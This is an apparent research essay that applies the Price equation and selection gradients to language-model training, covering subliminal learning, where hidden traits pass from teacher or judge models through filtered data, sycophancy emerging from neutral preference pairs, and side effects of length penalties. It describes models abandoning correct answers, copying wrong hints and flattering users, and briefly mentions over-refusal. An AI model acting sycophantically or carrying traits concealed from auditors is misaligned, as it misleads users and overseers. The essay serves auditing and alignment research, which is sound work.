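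These formulas assume that one stage finishes before the next begins. Hamon (2005), in *Measurement of Concurrent Selection Episodes*, notes that survival and reproduction often overlap and proposes a method for such cases. If a pipeline runs several checks on every text and keeps only those that pass all of them, the order of the checks doesn't change which texts remain, but each check's share of S depends on the order in which the auditor counts them. Treating the checks as a single filter is simpler.

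### Repeated rounds of generating and filtering

If a developer trains a model on the kept texts, samples new ones from it and filters again, the side effects accumulate. If each new model reproduces the kept texts' distribution exactly, two rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as a single best-of-256, because each final text is the best of 16 texts that were each the best of 16. The average score rises by 1.77 standard deviations in the first round and by about 1.06 in the second. A trait that has a correlation of 0.3 with the score rises by 0.53 and then 0.32 standard deviations.

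The later gain is smaller because the first round leaves less variation to select from. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for the loop described earlier, in which a chooser picks among K candidates with probabilities based on exp(r). Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The variance shrinks toward zero, and the model ends up producing only the responses with the highest available reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model. The average level of a hitchhiking trait therefore becomes its average among the original model's top-scoring responses.

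An experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, shows a hitchhiking trait accumulating. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and the filter kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier could label with high confidence. The filter didn't select for class directly, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became more unequal over the rounds. When two-thirds of the training weight went to real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

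*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter choosers who deliberately picked misleading samples.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider a loop with two reward functions, one of which is chosen at random for each choice. Under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of the responses that each reward favors, instead of converging on one kind. The shares are close to how often each reward applies, as long as each gives low scores to the responses the other favors. A trait found only in the responses that one reward favors would then spread through only part of the output, but a trait common to both groups, such as length, could still spread through all of it.

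All these results assume that the choosers' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift toward the average features of the model's current output. If the model trains only on its own selected outputs, a response with a large enough initial lead in both the model's output and users' preferences eventually takes over. If every round includes enough outside data, the model and its users reach the same final state wherever they began.

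If preferences drift, a hitchhiking trait could become directly selected. In this model, people come to like whatever features the outputs have, including ones they didn't originally care about. If headings become common because they accompany detail, users may start to expect headings and choose answers for them. An audit from the first round would then no longer describe users' preferences. Wei and colleagues tested their theory with simulated preferences, so how often this happens with real users is unknown.

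### Subliminal learning

A developer may try to remove an unwanted trait by discarding every text that shows it, but a model trained on the remaining texts can still acquire the trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

*Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers use fine-tuning or an instruction to give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats. The teacher then writes text on unrelated subjects, often just lists of numbers. The researchers discard any text with a formatting fault or a possible link to the trait, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher. After training, it names cats more often than before when asked about its favorite animal.

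An auditor would not have detected a love of cats in those numbers by measuring any trait on their list. The filter had removed every visible sign of it, so S and β for "mentions cats" would both be zero among the kept texts.

In that experiment the trait comes from the teacher that wrote the texts, but selection alone can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes Logit-Linear Selection, a method that picks examples from an existing preference dataset according to how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait. The teacher doesn't write any of them. Preference pairs can also make a model more sycophantic without containing any sycophantic answers, as Blank and colleagues found with OLMo 3's data.

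*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass its preference to a student model. Small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, with an instruction or extra training that made it prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the student more likely to write high-scoring lists. The student received no text written by the judge. Kim and Choi compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred another animal.

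Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a check on the validity of the lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved clearly toward its judge's animal, and removing the part of the reward that differed between the judges removed the effect. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful cases the animals that students named hardly changed. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, these traits did appear in the students' answers.

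Their explanation has the same form as S = Cov(w, z). To a first approximation, a training step moves the student toward a preference according to the covariance between the judge's scores and a quantity k. For each list, k measures how much more probable the list becomes when the student's weights move toward that preference. The trait under selection is therefore k, which depends on the student's weights as well as the text. An auditor could calculate it only by knowing which preference to look for.

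Some visible traces remained. Judges of invented words favored lists that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favored larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. An auditor who happened to measure the size of the numbers might have noticed a shift, but could hardly have guessed that it came with a preference for elephants. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also presents evidence that the hidden signal comes from arbitrary details of a model's weights rather than from meaning in the text.

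It is still uncertain how much this matters in practice. Transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same base model, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another model family. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Researchers have also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it uses LoRA to fine-tune those models for customers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait can disappear if the student's instructions change between training and testing. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly as each student became the next one's teacher.

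Using a teacher or judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but checking for a hidden trait requires training a model and testing its behavior. Kim and Choi's paired design is a good template because a student trained with a different judge shows which changes would have happened anyway. The tests should cover more than the traits the developer suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a different, related one, which a test for the original preference would miss.

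## How training passes selected traits to the model

The selection differential S describes the texts a chooser keeps. Developers usually care more about what the model writes after training on those texts, and the change in the model can differ from S in size and even direction. Animal breeders have a similar problem, because they choose the parents but want to know about the offspring.

### Survivors and their offspring

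Breeders predict the change in a single trait by multiplying the selection differential by the trait's heritability, according to *The ‘algebra of evolution’*. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and heritability is the share of that difference that passes to the next generation. If the chosen parents are 2 kg heavier than average and heritability is 0.3, the offspring should be about 0.6 kg heavier than average.

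For several traits, *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* gives the formula as

R = GP⁻¹S = Gβ

R is the change in each trait's mean from one generation to the next, and G is the matrix of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. The gradients β are the same as in S = Pβ, but G replaces P.

A trait can therefore change in the offspring without shifting among the survivors. Suppose selection acts only on trait 1, with a gradient of 0.3. Genes that raise trait 1 also raise trait 2, giving a heritable covariance of 0.2, but living conditions push the traits in opposite directions and contribute a covariance of −0.2. The two covariances cancel, so the traits are uncorrelated in the animals and S for trait 2 is zero. The mean of trait 2 still rises by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the next generation.

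A trait can even evolve in the opposite direction from S. *Bigger Is Fitter?* reports that heavier voles in a wild population had more reproductive success over their lifetimes, so S for body mass was positive, but the population evolved toward lower mass. The researchers split S into a negative genetic part and a larger, positive environmental part. Conditions such as plentiful food or few parasites could make a vole both heavy and successful, but its offspring didn't inherit those conditions.

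The breeders' formula assumes that the analysis includes every genetically correlated trait that affects fitness. *The 'algebra of evolution'* describes this assumption as more plausible in artificial selection, where breeders choose parents by traits they have measured. A filter with a written rule has the same advantage, but a developer still needs a substitute for G.

### What takes the place of G

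A language model has no genes, but it uses the same weights to write every response, so one change to the weights can alter many traits. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of traits, with coefficient bⱼ on trait j. Let Tⱼ be the average level of trait j in the model's responses, and let ∇Tⱼ be its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises Tⱼ fastest. If training takes one small step in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, trait i changes by approximately

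ΔTᵢ = η(Mᵢ₁b₁ + Mᵢ₂b₂ + … + Mᵢₙbₙ), where Mᵢⱼ = ∇Tᵢ · ∇Tⱼ

and η is the step size. The entry Mᵢⱼ is positive when changing the weights to raise trait j also raises trait i. The whole expression is ΔT = ηMb, which has the same form as R = Gβ.

A toy model can store a separate adjustable number for each response to a prompt and start with all responses equally likely. M is then proportional to P, so the covariances among the responses are enough to predict the first step. In a neural network, M depends on the network and can link traits that are uncorrelated in the text. Training on the same pairs can therefore change two models differently, and an auditor who has only the pairs can't calculate M.

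### The transmission term

The full Price equation covers any such change, whatever its cause. If each individual's trait changes by Δz between the two generations, the new mean is E[w(z + Δz)]. Subtracting the old mean gives

change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

In Price's equation, the covariance is the selection differential, and the second term is the transmission term. Andy Gardner's *Price's equation made clear* describes transmission as everything that doesn't come from changes in frequency.

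Suppose a filter keeps responses that average 53 words longer than the original candidates, but the model trained on them writes responses only 40 words longer than before. If w describes the filter, selection contributes 53 words and transmission contributes −13. The −13 includes what the model failed to learn from the kept responses, plus any side effects of training.

The equation divides a change that has already happened into parts. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes this point with an example about songs people pick up from those who influence them. Every quantity in the equation comes from data the researchers already have, and the covariance may differ in the next generation. To forecast a model's behavior, a developer needs an additional assumption about how the model generalises.

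### Following a trait through reinforcement learning

Soubki and colleagues apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. For each response they define

ω = probability after the training step / probability before it

The average of ω is 1, so ω behaves like relative fitness. If s is a response's score on a trait, the trait's average changes by Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

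An auditor's w records which responses the chooser kept, while this ω records what training did to every response the model could write, including those nobody scored. ω therefore already includes the effects of generalisation. In the filter example, Cov(ω, s) would be 40 words and the transmission term would be zero, because a text has the same length whichever version of the model wrote it.

To estimate the covariance, Soubki and colleagues sample responses from the model before a training step, score them, and calculate how probable those responses are after the step. Because the method needs the updated model, they describe it as accounting rather than forecasting.

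The first test of the equation was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative. The equation matched these changes exactly, as it must when a program can add up all 8,192 prompt-response combinations. The more useful result is that a trait can spread even when it has no effect on the reward.

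### Rewarding correct answers and getting obedience to hints

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options, and most prompts included a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer matched the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 new questions.

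To measure sycophancy, they showed the model each question with one wrong hint and then with another. The score is the chance that the model picks a wrong option when the hint suggests it, minus the chance that it picks the same option when the hint suggests a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The score ended near zero in the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

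A calculation suggests why the dividing line lies between 25% and 50%. Suppose the model starts by guessing at random among the four options, so a quarter of its answers match the hint. A correct answer matches the hint only when the hint is right. If hints are right half the time, half of the rewarded answers match, and S for matching the hint is +25 percentage points. If hints are right 25% of the time, S is zero.

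Selection favors answers that match the hint much less when the model can do the arithmetic. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly without using the hint, and spreads its mistakes evenly, about 48% of its answers match a hint that is right half the time. Among its correct answers, 50% match, so S is less than 2 points. The strong effect in this small model may therefore not occur in models that rarely need the hint.

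### Is following hints really a hitchhiking trait?

For a single response, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it matches the hint, so a regression of the reward on correctness and matching would give matching a gradient of zero.

But copying the hint also produces answers. If hints are right 90% of the time, a model that always copies them earns the reward on 90% of questions without doing any arithmetic. Under the definition that Dai and colleagues use, copying is indirectly selected, because it earns the reward by causing another trait, correct answers. Similarly, a longer jaw may help a snake survive only by letting it swallow larger prey. The trait in the simulation does not help earn the reward even indirectly, so it is a clearer case of hitchhiking.

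The covariance can be positive for a trait the reward targets, for a strategy that earns the reward, and for a trait that merely accompanies success, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

An analyst could also regress ω on several traits together, which would split the covariance into direct and indirect parts, as Lande and Arnold did. Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the same regression approach for learning algorithms in general, with a model's parameters in place of traits, which gives a covariance matrix multiplied by partial regression coefficients. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) cites work that uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's counterfactual methods to interpret the Price equation and selection gradients causally. These methods need assumptions about what causes what, and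 in the hint experiment the answer depends on whether the analyst asks about single responses or strategies.

### Traits inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that don't appear in the text. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and followed 15 internal features, which a sparse autoencoder had found in one of the model's middle layers. Before training, five correlated most positively with correct answers, five correlated most negatively, and five had almost no correlation.

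At first they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so a given text always had the same feature scores and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, features positively correlated with the reward generally rose and negatively correlated ones fell, leveling off after about three to five updates. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, but because the equation is an identity, this mostly confirms that 512 samples per step were enough. The more informative result is that a feature's correlation with the reward before training indicated which way it would move.

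When every layer was trained, the same text could produce different feature scores before and after an update. The transmission term was on average 55.2% as large as the total change for positively correlated features and 2.1% as large for negatively correlated ones.

Selection and transmission moved one feature in opposite directions. Over the first three updates, selection raised its average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, for a net fall of 0.05. Fresh samples confirmed both signs in all three runs. Texts that had strongly activated the feature became more common, but the updated model represented those texts differently. Someone monitoring only the average would have wrongly concluded that training was selecting against the feature. Developers who monitor a model's internal features can check for this by running the same texts through the model before and after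 an update.

### How much sycophancy comes before preference training?

Sharma and colleagues found that labelers slightly prefer agreement, and this preference is a common explanation for sycophantic models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The developers trained each model first to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preference pairs.

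Yang and colleagues used three tests. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, and another how often it sides with an opinion the user has expressed. The third looks at advice, for instance whether the model validates the user's feelings or accepts a questionable premise. These are the scores, in percent, immediately before and after preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
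|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Sycophantic advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

In all nine cases, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

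The 92% figure somewhat understates the largest increase. A model that sided with and against users equally often would score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3's earlier score of 84.8% is 92% of its later score, but if sycophancy is measured as the excess over 50%, only 83% of it was there beforehand. OLMo 3's opinion score also rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later reinforcement learning stage. Yang and colleagues could not score the responses from that stage because the developers had released only the prompts and rewards.

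Human preferences may have influenced the earlier stages too. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote many of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so some sycophancy may have started in preference data and reached the new models through those examples. That can't account for all of it, since all three models sided with users on 71–72% of opinions before fine-tuning.

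Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they found a direction in its internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. They then scored each training text by how far the model's activity on it pointed toward agreement. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three preference datasets, but training on those datasets raised some sycophancy scores and lowered others. After training, Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers less often, even though the chosen responses in its data had scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

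One reason may be that the measure picks up more than sycophancy. The highest-scoring fine-tuning sets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consisted of math problems about named people, such as a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring texts often contain personal names and cheerful words. Their tests of the models' behavior are therefore better evidence than their scores for the data.

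Their results matter for an audit because S measures a change, not the starting level. Training on a preference dataset with no selection for sycophancy can leave a very sycophantic model just as sycophantic. An auditor should test the model before preference training and also examine the fine-tuning examples. Without the discarded candidates, though, the auditor can tell from those examples only how common a trait is, not how strongly anyone selected for it.

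### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues found a larger effect of preference training in one of the same models, OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before preference training and 31.6% of the time afterwards.

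The preference pairs contained almost nothing that could have taught this directly. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model didn't give in to a mistaken user in any of these. Blank and colleagues also had an AI judge score how far each response endorsed the user's views, from 0 to 1, without knowing which response was chosen. Chosen responses scored 0.010 lower on average than rejected ones, so S for agreement was about −0.005. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

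The tendency to switch to a wrong answer appears to come from the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, the chosen response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. On the same 1,000 questions, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained new versions of OLMo 3 on responses from 15 pairings of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

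They suggest that training on such pairs teaches the student to prefer whatever is more typical of the chosen writer than of the rejected one. As in subliminal learning, the texts don't visibly contain the trait, but here the writers and the student often came from different model families.

An experiment with Tülu 3 strengthens the case. The model's original preference pairs, in which an AI judge had labeled responses from a large pool of models, lowered its switching rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but had Qwen3-32B write every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

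The sycophancy of the models that wrote the responses doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen3-14B switched slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet choosing the 14B model's responses over the 4B model's nearly doubled OLMo 3's rate, to 24.5%. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably matters too. But size alone can't explain the results either. The 7B version of OLMo 2 was more sycophantic than the 32B version, and choosing the 7B model's responses over the 32B model's raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while the reverse left it at 11.9%.

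Blank and colleagues' result with the original labels reversed is also hard to interpret. With Qwen3-0.6B's responses as the chosen ones, OLMo 3's switching rate fell to 0.6%. But its accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, and it still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer. The student seems to have picked up its weak teacher's habits in general, including repeating its first answer unless the user offered another.

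The choice of challenge also helps reconcile this study with the one by Yang and colleagues. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% afterwards, so the rate could hardly rise. When the user only objected, the rate more than doubled. Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers and Tülu 3 less likely, and they differ mainly on how much OLMo 3 changed.

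The number of training examples is a poor guide to their effect, although Yang and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning matters more than preference training because it contains 7 to 43 times as many. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only to imitate the chosen responses, its switching rate rose to 21.3%. Training on both the chosen and rejected responses raised it to 31.6%, so the contrast between them has an effect of its own.

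### Auditing the writers as well as the texts

An auditor who scored OLMo 3's preference data for agreement would have found slight selection against agreement and approved the dataset. Scoring more text traits might not have helped, because the trait that changed was how the model responds to a challenge, and almost none of the pairs contained a challenge. In terms of ΔT = ηMb, preferring one writer's style changed the weights in a way that also affected behavior outside the dataset.

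The auditor could have noticed the risk by testing the models that wrote the responses, given a record of which model wrote each one. The auditor measures each model's sycophancy rate separately, then averages those rates over the chosen responses and over the rejected ones, weighting each model by the number of responses it wrote in that group. A large gap between the two averages is a warning even if the responses look neutral. The gap can't identify the cause, because models that differ in sycophancy also differ in other traits. If every pair compares the same two models, no regression can separate the effect of sycophancy from the effects of those other traits.

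Blank and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to find the pairs most closely linked to sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect. Using responses from a more varied pool of models worked better. Training OLMo 3 only on the half of the data that GPT-4.1 had judged, which contained responses from 23 models, raised its switching rate to 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for the half with responses from two fixed models.

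The most direct check is to train a model on the data and test it, but a small trial could easily miss the problem. With 10,000 random pairs from the two-writer half, OLMo 3's rate rose only from 12.5% to 14.3%. With 50,000 pairs it reached 27.3%, and matching the effect of the full dataset took about 75,000.

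## Correcting the data or reward after an audit

If an audit finds that the kept answers are longer than the developer wants, the developer can change the reward, the preference data or the candidates that the chooser compares. The right choice depends mostly on whether the chooser favors length itself or length is a hitchhiker that comes with another trait the chooser favors.

### Matching the correction to the trait

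The simplest correction is a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each extra word. A more careful developer estimates how much the reward depends on length and subtracts only that contribution. Balancing changes the data instead, by dropping or reweighting pairs until the longer answer wins half the time. Relabelling reverses the preference label in selected pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals. Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random.

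| Correction | If the chooser rewards the unwanted trait | If the trait only hitchhikes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Works if its size matches the reward for the trait | Also reduces the wanted traits that accompany it |
| Subtracting the contribution estimated with all traits in the regression | Removes the reward for the trait | Does nothing, because the estimate is near zero |
| Balancing pairs | Cancels the trait's whole shift, including any indirect part | Creates a penalty on the trait |
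| Relabelling pairs | Works if the developer can find the bad labels | Adds errors, because the labels were right |
| Adding ties | Shrinks the reward for the trait towards zero | Does little |
| Changing the candidates | Leaves the chooser's bias in place | Weakens the correlation behind the shift |

Penalising a hitchhiking trait can also weaken selection for the trait the developer wants. In the earlier example with substance, length and confidence, a length penalty with a gradient of −0.21 cancels the rise in length but also cuts the shift in substance from 0.32 to 0.19, a loss of 39%. To restore the original shift in substance without lengthening the answers, the developer would have to make every gradient, including the penalty, about 1.65 times as strong.

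Confidence was a direct target in the same example, with a gradient of 0.10. Removing exactly that reward lowers the shift in confidence from 0.16 to 0.06 and barely affects substance, which still rises by 0.30. The remaining 0.06 comes from selection on substance, so a developer who kept increasing the penalty until confidence stopped rising would start to suppress substance too.

To estimate a trait's contribution to the reward, the developer has to include the wanted traits in the regression. Regressing the reward on length alone would give a slope of 0.21 in this example, and subtracting 0.21 times length from the reward is the same as applying the harmful penalty.

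Balancing a dataset by length can create a penalty on length that nobody chose. After balancing, S for length is zero. If substance still helps answers win and long answers still have more of it, the two-trait formula gives length a gradient of (0 − r × S for substance) / (1 − r²), which is negative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preference dataset by length, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When Bu and colleagues applied the same correction to the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, so the loss of accuracy can vary a lot.

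Reweighting pairs carries a similar risk. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues reweighted pairs to make a reward model less biased, and its accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

### Linear reliance as a selection gradient

Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward model depends on each trait with what they call linear reliance:

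g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

Here φ is the list of a response's trait scores, r is its reward, and the averages are over the audit distribution, the responses used to examine the reward model. With a single trait, g is the average of the trait score times the reward, divided by the average of the squared trait score.

This formula can mislead if the traits and rewards don't average zero. Suppose a reward model gives every response a score of 5, and lengths have a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 100. The average of length times reward is 1,000 and the average squared length is 50,000, so g is 0.02 per word, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. A developer who subtracted this supposed effect of length would take off 2 points for every extra 100 words.

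The solution is to subtract each prompt's average from the trait scores and rewards first. The averages of products then become covariances, and

g = P⁻¹ Cov(φ, r)

This is the selection gradient, β = P⁻¹S, with reward in place of relative fitness. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this centred version because, like the best policy, it doesn't change when the same amount is added to the reward of every answer to a prompt.

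Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise the reward r minus a penalty of strength τ for diverging from the starting model. As in the retraining loop described earlier, each response's relative fitness under the best policy is exp(r/τ) divided by the average of exp(r/τ) for that prompt. When r/τ varies little, this is approximately 1 + (r − average r)/τ, so β is approximately g/τ.

Subtracting g₁φ₁ from the reward sets the reliance on trait 1 to zero and leaves the reliance on every other trait unchanged. But because S = Pβ, the other traits' averages can still move. The shift in trait 2 changes by about −P₂₁g₁/τ, because it no longer includes indirect selection through trait 1.

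Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that moves another unwanted trait without improving the true quality of the answers. They describe it as optimization pressure moving from one trait to another. In this linear case, though, the reward for the second trait hasn't increased, and only the indirect part of its shift has changed.

Whether a length penalty raises or lowers confidence depends on how the two traits are correlated. In the earlier example, confident answers tended to be longer, so the penalty would lower confidence. But hedging also takes words, so confident answers could instead be shorter. If the correlation were −0.3, the same penalty of −0.21 would raise confidence by about 0.06 standard deviations.

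### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using scores from an existing reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

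They tested each trained model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an academic knowledge test, and on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which need a written answer. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was correct. This numerical measure of confidence may not match how certain a response sounds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
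|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty made answers 17% shorter, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But the model got more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one 65% of the time, down from 72%. Training without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty was responsible.

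Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points, and higher stated confidence accounts for the other 4. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to correct. Setting λ = 4 brought answers back to about their original length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, when answers were shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an excessive penalty, but weaker evidence about one that only undoes the bias.

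Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging while the reward model continued to favor confident answers. They did not directly test whether the trained model's rewards depended more on confidence. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so the side effect may well differ elsewhere. They cite Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar penalty to three other models and found that the remaining problem was that the models were too cautious and refused too often.

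### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. An AI judge labeled whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior.

After accounting for differences between models and posts, endorsing responses were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other responses (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), perhaps because it takes longer to explain why someone was wrong. If the same pattern holds among a policy's candidate answers, penalizing length would favor endorsement.

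A different measure of sycophancy gave a weaker result. The models had answered a separate question about whether the poster was at fault. When their verdict cleared the poster, their responses were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval included zero. The two measures agreed on 72.1% of responses.

The penalty experiment showed no clear change in how often the model abandoned correct answers when challenged, but that may have little to do with whether it endorses someone's behavior. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either a reward model's length bias or its sycophancy bias increased the other too. A developer can't assume the direction of the link between length and sycophancy and has to measure it in the policy's own answers.

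### Why testing the reward model alone isn't enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always show how the correction will affect a trained policy, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

They classify a correction by two changes in the policy, one in true quality and one in the other unwanted traits:

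- In a successful correction, quality rises and no other unwanted trait moves.
- In a contaminated success, quality rises but another unwanted trait moves.
- In a substitution, another unwanted trait moves and quality doesn't rise.
- In an overcorrection, quality falls and no other unwanted trait moves.

The proof uses an example with three traits, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality is valuable, but the reward model adds up all three. In the audit distribution, the traits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the reliance on each is 1. The correction subtracts length, leaving a reward of confidence plus quality.

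The developer could apply this reward to any of four starting policies, which differ only in how the traits are correlated in their responses. Removing the reward for length changes each other trait by minus its correlation with length, divided by τ. With τ = 1, the results are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
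|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audited responses, their rewards and their true quality are identical in all four cases, so any score based only on them is also identical, even though the outcomes differ.

Confidence falls in the third row, which most people wouldn't describe as replacing one bias with another, but the definition counts movement in either direction. The proof would still hold if only increases counted, because changing that row's first correlation to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5, and quality still falls.

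### How far the proof reaches

The example uses normal distributions and a linear reward, but the conclusion doesn't depend on real data having either. One set of cases that audit scores can't distinguish is enough to prove that no audit score always works, but it doesn't show how often audits mislead developers in practice.

Audit scores give some indication of how well a reward model will work. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to conclude that a correction had no side effects.

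The most important assumption is that the audited responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. The four policies differ in their correlations, and the audit includes no responses from any of them. If the auditor samples from the policy the developer is about to train, the proof no longer applies. The auditor can then weight each response by exp(r/τ), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compare the weighted averages of quality and the other traits.

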